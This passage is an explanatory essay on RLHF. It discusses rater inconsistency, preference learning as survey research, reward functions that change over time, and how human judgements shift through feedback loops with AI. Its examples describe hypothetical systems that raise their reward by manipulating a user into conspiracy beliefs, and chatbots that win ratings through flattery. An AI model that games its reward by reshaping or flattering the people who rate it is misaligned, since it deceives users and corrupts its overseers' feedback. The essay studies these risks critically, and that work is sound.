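In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the time a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

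Random answers do limited damage to a reward model. If nobody cares how a chatbot returns a greeting, raters choose at random and the estimated difference in reward between two replies is near zero, which is correct. If 70% of raters choose response A over response B nine times out of ten and the other 30% choose at random, A wins 78% of the time. The estimated difference falls from 2.2 to 1.3, but A still has the higher estimated reward.

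Inconsistency is more serious when it leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because somebody who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

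Asking raters the same question twice may not reveal that they interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can answer consistently. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might build a separate reward model for each rater, when a clearer question would have been enough.

Survey researchers have dealt with such problems for decades. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a chatbot may say. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including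 how developers define what a question measures and which population the raters represent.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also regard raters' judgements as survey measurements, and their experiments showed that deliberately training raters or slightly changing the wording of questions can shift their answers. If the wording helps to produce the preference, developers influence the result when they choose the wording. D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose much more about how they select and instruct raters.

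Ghafouri and colleagues accept the standard approach as a reasonable approximation when raters agree on what they are judging, already have stable views, and are asked a question that captures those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions. Developers increasingly ask raters about harm, politics and emotional support, and those questions often don't meet them.

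### A machine that gains by changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose wants change. Its model includes both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The machine's actions can change the world, the cognitive state or both.

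When a person's preferences change, the same action can be worth −100 to them today and 100 next week. The usual goal of maximizing reward is therefore incomplete until someone decides which of the person's preferences, earlier or later, should determine the reward.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His rewards for each step are as follows.

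| Bob's state before the step | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment. If it shows him conspiracy theories at all five steps, it scores −100 at the first, when he objects, and 100 at each of the other four, for a total of 300. Doing nothing scores only 50, so the system does better by changing what he wants. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so changing him gives a higher total only when there are at least three steps.

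The next table compares the five-step totals when different versions of Bob do the scoring.

| Whose wants count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 300 | 50 |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 50 |
| Bob's at the start | −500 | 50 |

Scoring a system by what a person wants at each moment rewards it for making him easier to please, even though this method seems to respect him as he is at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare it to recommender systems that count clicks as they happen.

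One advantage of scoring by final wants is that people often understand their interests better later. But this method ignores the earlier Bob's objections. Even over a single step, the system would convert him, because the new Bob gives 100 points to the action that changed him. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity with standard RLHF for chatbots. Raters judge a response after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by winning them over, for example with flattery.

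Scoring by initial wants protects Bob in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his reward function, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Scoring by initial wants can also lead to changes the person later regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he hates it.

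Carroll and colleagues examine five more standards, and each has a cost:

- Using the wants that people would have developed without the machine gives up on helping them to develop better ones, and would still make the poet miserable.
- Forbidding the machine to alter how a person's wants develop may leave it with almost nothing to do.
- Looking only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation, but encourages clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.
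- Choosing one set of wants as the correct one requires somebody to make that choice, and serving those wants can still change the person.
- Acting only when every possible version of the person would be at least as satisfied as with inaction is the safest standard, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

There is no obvious limit to the scores that Bob's two selves could give. If his ordinary self truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, it may seem unfair not to let him score the first step at −1,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score in reply. Adding their scores also assumes that both selves use the same scale, an assumption that philosophers and economists dispute even for different people.

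A second example shows why measuring the rewards better can't settle the matter. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Her rewards are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would accept the trainer and reject the conspiracy theories, but a formula that uses only the rewards and how they change has to treat the two cases alike. More information could distinguish them, such as what Diana thinks of being changed in this way, but the model has no direct way to represent a person's opinion about moving from one set of wants to another.

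All these examples are invented, and they assume that the machine is given every reward function and how people change from one to another. They prove that each standard can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users.

### Learning a machine's bias

Experiments have shown that people's judgements can change when they use a machine trained on other people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

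The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A program that tries to be right as often as possible can exaggerate a small bias like this. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and the pictures give no clue which ones, the best strategy is to say "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The network then called every group sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it did not exaggerate the bias.

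A new group of people then did the task with the first network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. More importantly, their initial answers also shifted. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block with it and 61.4% in the last.

The researchers also replaced the network with people who had studied earlier participants' answers. These people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and participants who then worked with their answers did not become more biased. The bias did grow when the researchers presented the network as a person, or people's answers as an AI's, but less than when participants knowingly worked with the network.

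This is good evidence that people can absorb a machine's errors, because the researchers measured participants' judgements beforehand and controlled what they saw. But the task had correct answers, so it tested perception rather than what people want. The researchers also didn't train a second network on the shifted answers, so the experiment didn't complete the loop. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the loop can also help them.

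Research on flattery comes closer to showing a change in what people want. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the chatbot and preference for it. A developer who trained the next chatbot on these people's choices would be training it partly on preferences that the last one had helped create.

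Pedreschi and colleagues want to make such loops, which they call coevolution, the subject of a new field between AI and the study of complex systems. They want to study whole populations that use recommenders, maps and chatbots for years, which no laboratory can reproduce. The experiment with faces was convincing because the researchers had a record of what the machine showed each person and a measurement from before that person used it. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually lack these, so they can't tell whether a change in people's choices came from the machine, from their friends or from the news.

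### Whether a reward function is the right picture

One response to changing wants is to give each version of the person a separate reward function, as Carroll and colleagues do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more radical criticism, arguing that preferences are not the basic material of human values. On this view, people form preferences from their reasons and values, and a reward function records only the resulting preferences. For example, someone may give an answer a low score because it is false or because it is condescending, and the score doesn't show which.

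They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician. If she valued the two careers exactly equally, an extra $100 a year for nurses would make her choose nursing. It probably wouldn't, so she doesn't value them equally, yet she doesn't think either is better. No reward function can represent this, because it gives each career a number, and if two numbers aren't equal, one is larger.

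The Bradley–Terry model can still predict her choice quite well. If the extra $100 adds 0.04 to the reward for nursing, the predicted chance that she chooses it rises from 50% to 51%, a change too small to notice in the data. But an assistant that acts on the model by maximising this reward would enrol her in nursing school because of the extra $100, even though she had not made up her mind.

Defenders of reward learning can reply that they never needed a complete theory of value. Lambert describes preference data as a "proxy signal" for what people want from a model. *Lecture 8* of his RLHF Book course says that preferences drift and depend on framing, and that a reward model reduces their many dimensions to one number. Researchers have nevertheless used this approximation to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip and to make chatbots far more useful.

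Reward functions are also more flexible than the criticism may suggest. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen a standard for handling changes in what people want, an ordinary reward function can express it exactly, provided that the state includes the whole history of the interaction. But the proof doesn't help anyone choose the standard.

The two sides agree about more than their titles suggest. Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. They object to using it for assistants that help with many parts of a person's life. They propose that everyone affected by such an assistant negotiate and agree on standards that suit its role, such as what a good assistant should do. Such a standard could forbid the assistant from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and nobody would first need to calculate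 what he would think of the change afterwards.

The proposal still faces the problems of measurement, because somebody has to ask people which standards they accept. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their warning about unstable answers to the written principles that guide some chatbots. Negotiation might lead to more considered answers than a quick rating does, but experiments would need to test this.

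### Studying a moving target

If people change as machines learn from them, results in both fields can go out of date. A choice model that fits people who have never used a chatbot may fit worse once they use one every day. If its predictions failed, a psychologist would not know whether the theory was always wrong or people had changed. Even collecting data for a model such as Centaur could affect the result, because participants who learn that their answers will train an AI may choose differently, as participants in the ultimatum game did.

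A science of choice is still possible, because the way people change may be more stable than what they want at any moment. Carroll and colleagues outline how a program could learn the way people change. It would fit a separate reward function to people in each cognitive state, then use records of many people over time to estimate how the machine's actions move them from one state to another. The method assumes that different people share the same cognitive states and change in the same way, and that researchers can tell which state somebody is in. Nobody can yet do this for ordinary life. Finding out which states matter and how to recognise them is work for psychologists, so AI developers need their help even more when people's wants change.

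A system would also need this knowledge to change people on purpose. A program that knew nothing about how Bob changes could convert him only by accident, but one with an accurate model of how he changes could do it deliberately. A better understanding of people therefore improves the machine only if someone has first decided which changes the machine may cause.

When a system changes its users, it is also harder to test whether a better choice model leads to a better system. Comparing two systems on the same recorded choices is not enough if each would change its users differently. Researchers would have to assign people to the systems at random, ask them what they want before and after, and judge the results by both sets of answers. If one system does better by both, there is strong reason to think it is an improvement. If it does better only by the later answers, it may have helped people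 discover what they want, or it may have made them easier to satisfy.
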